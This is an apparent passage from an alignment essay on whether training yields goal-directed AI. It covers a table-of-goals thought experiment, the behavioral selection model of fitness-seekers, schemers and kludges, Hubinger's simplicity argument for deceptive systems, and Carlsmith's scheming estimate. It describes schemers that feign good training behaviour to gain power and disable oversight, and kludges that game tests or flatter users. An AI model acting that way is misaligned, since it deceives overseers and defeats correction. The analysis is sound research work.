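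Other critics argued that training favors compact algorithms. An algorithm that needs few parameters leaves the rest free to vary, so more settings of the network implement it, and training is more likely to find one. Training would then be more likely to produce a search procedure with a simple objective than a large collection of responses to particular situations. One supporter of this view thought it held only for training on a very wide range of tasks, and that training on a single task would more likely produce the collection of responses.

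Defenders of the essay replied that constant searching uses computation that stored results would save. They also doubted that a program's length is the right measure for a network. Short search programs are short largely because they repeat the same few lines, but an ordinary network passes its input through a fixed sequence of layers with no loops. The Sokoban agents' network did have a loop, so their planning is only weak evidence that ordinary networks would develop search.

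### A table of goals

Even if the compression argument succeeds and training produces a general search procedure, the system still needs something to search for, and it could store that in a table. Consider an agent trained on 200 different games that uses one planning routine for all of them and stores an aim for each, such as capturing the king or crossing the line. If there are 16 kinds of aim, each entry takes 4 bits and the whole table takes 800. A single general goal, "win", would replace the table only if the agent could work out from any game's screen what counts as winning, using fewer than 800 extra bits of program. With 200,000 games the table would take 800,000 bits, so a general method would be much more likely to be shorter.

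The two designs choose the same moves in every training game but behave differently in an unfamiliar one. An agent with stored aims may recognize something from a game it knows, such as two groups of armed figures in different colours, and start shooting at the other group. If the new game rewards standing still for 30 seconds, the agent will be competently pursuing the wrong aim.

Alignment researchers disagree about whether the second design has one goal or many. Some argue that it has one, because an agent that can win games it has never seen must contain something that stays the same across them. Others argue that it has many, as animals do. An animal eats, rests, flees and looks after its young, and all of this tends to spread its genes, but it doesn't also aim to spread them. If it somehow learned that it could clone itself, it would probably carry on as before, whereas an animal that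 aimed to spread its genes would change its behaviour at once.

By the behavioural definition used for the single maze, the agent with stored aims is goal-directed within the games it knows, but it chooses its aim much as a lookup table would. We can't determine from a fixed set of training games which other games it will extend those aims to. Longer training on the same 200 games doesn't favour replacing the table of aims unless a shorter program has some advantage.

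### Whether there is a goal, and which one

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (December 2025) approaches the subject from the side of motives. As the follow-up post *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* summarizes it, training selects among *cognitive patterns*, meaning pieces of a system's thinking that influence what it does. The patterns most likely to survive are those whose actions in training do most to get them selected. Three kinds do this equally well:

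- *Fitness-seekers* aim directly at being selected, or at something close to it, such as reward.
- *Schemers* aim at being selected because it will give them power to use for some other goal later.
- *Kludges* pursue a set of separate aims that happen to lead to selection in the training environment, such as writing code tailored to known tests or flattering the user.

All three would act the same way in training, including exploiting a faulty reward whenever they could, but differently afterward. A schemer might try to disable human oversight, while a kludge is unlikely to pursue a competent strategy unlike anything in its training. The kludge resembles the agent with a table of aims, and nothing in the model implies that more steps on the same tasks would remove it.

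*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* also responds to criticism of the original post. Its most important concession is that the model leaves out what a system might conclude by reflecting on its own aims, which could be the main cause of its motives. The follow-up also predicts that motives will keep changing during use, especially once AI systems have better memory and can communicate with one another, much as culture has changed human motives since evolution shaped them. These changes would come from experience after training, so the limit of training on a fixed dataset would not predict them.

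The four-premise argument, if it worked, would show that a system pursues some goal, but not which one. The CoinRun agents that ignored the coin were goal-directed, but towards the wrong goal. For the linear classifier, we can at least state which kind of solution the method selects among those that fit. Nobody has a comparable result for goals, though Brown and Young's scores for colours and shapes are a small-scale start.

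Much of the discussion of AI risk is about which goal a trained system will have, and takes for granted that it will have one. Hubinger compares three kinds of system that would all behave perfectly in training. He pictures each as a model of the world, a procedure for planning, and an objective, and assumes that only the objective differs. He then compares how simple each objective is to specify. He thinks simplicity favours the deceptive system because almost any long-term objective will do for it, while the objectives of the other two have to specify what people want, or where to find it. He doesn't claim that real systems divide so neatly, and he calls the clean version of his story "almost certainly false".

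Carlsmith estimates about a 25% chance that a system will do well in training substantially as part of a plan to gain power later. He assumes the system is already coherently goal-directed, understands its own situation, and is somewhat more capable than a human. Doubts about whether long training produces a goal-directed system therefore don't change his estimate, only how often it applies.
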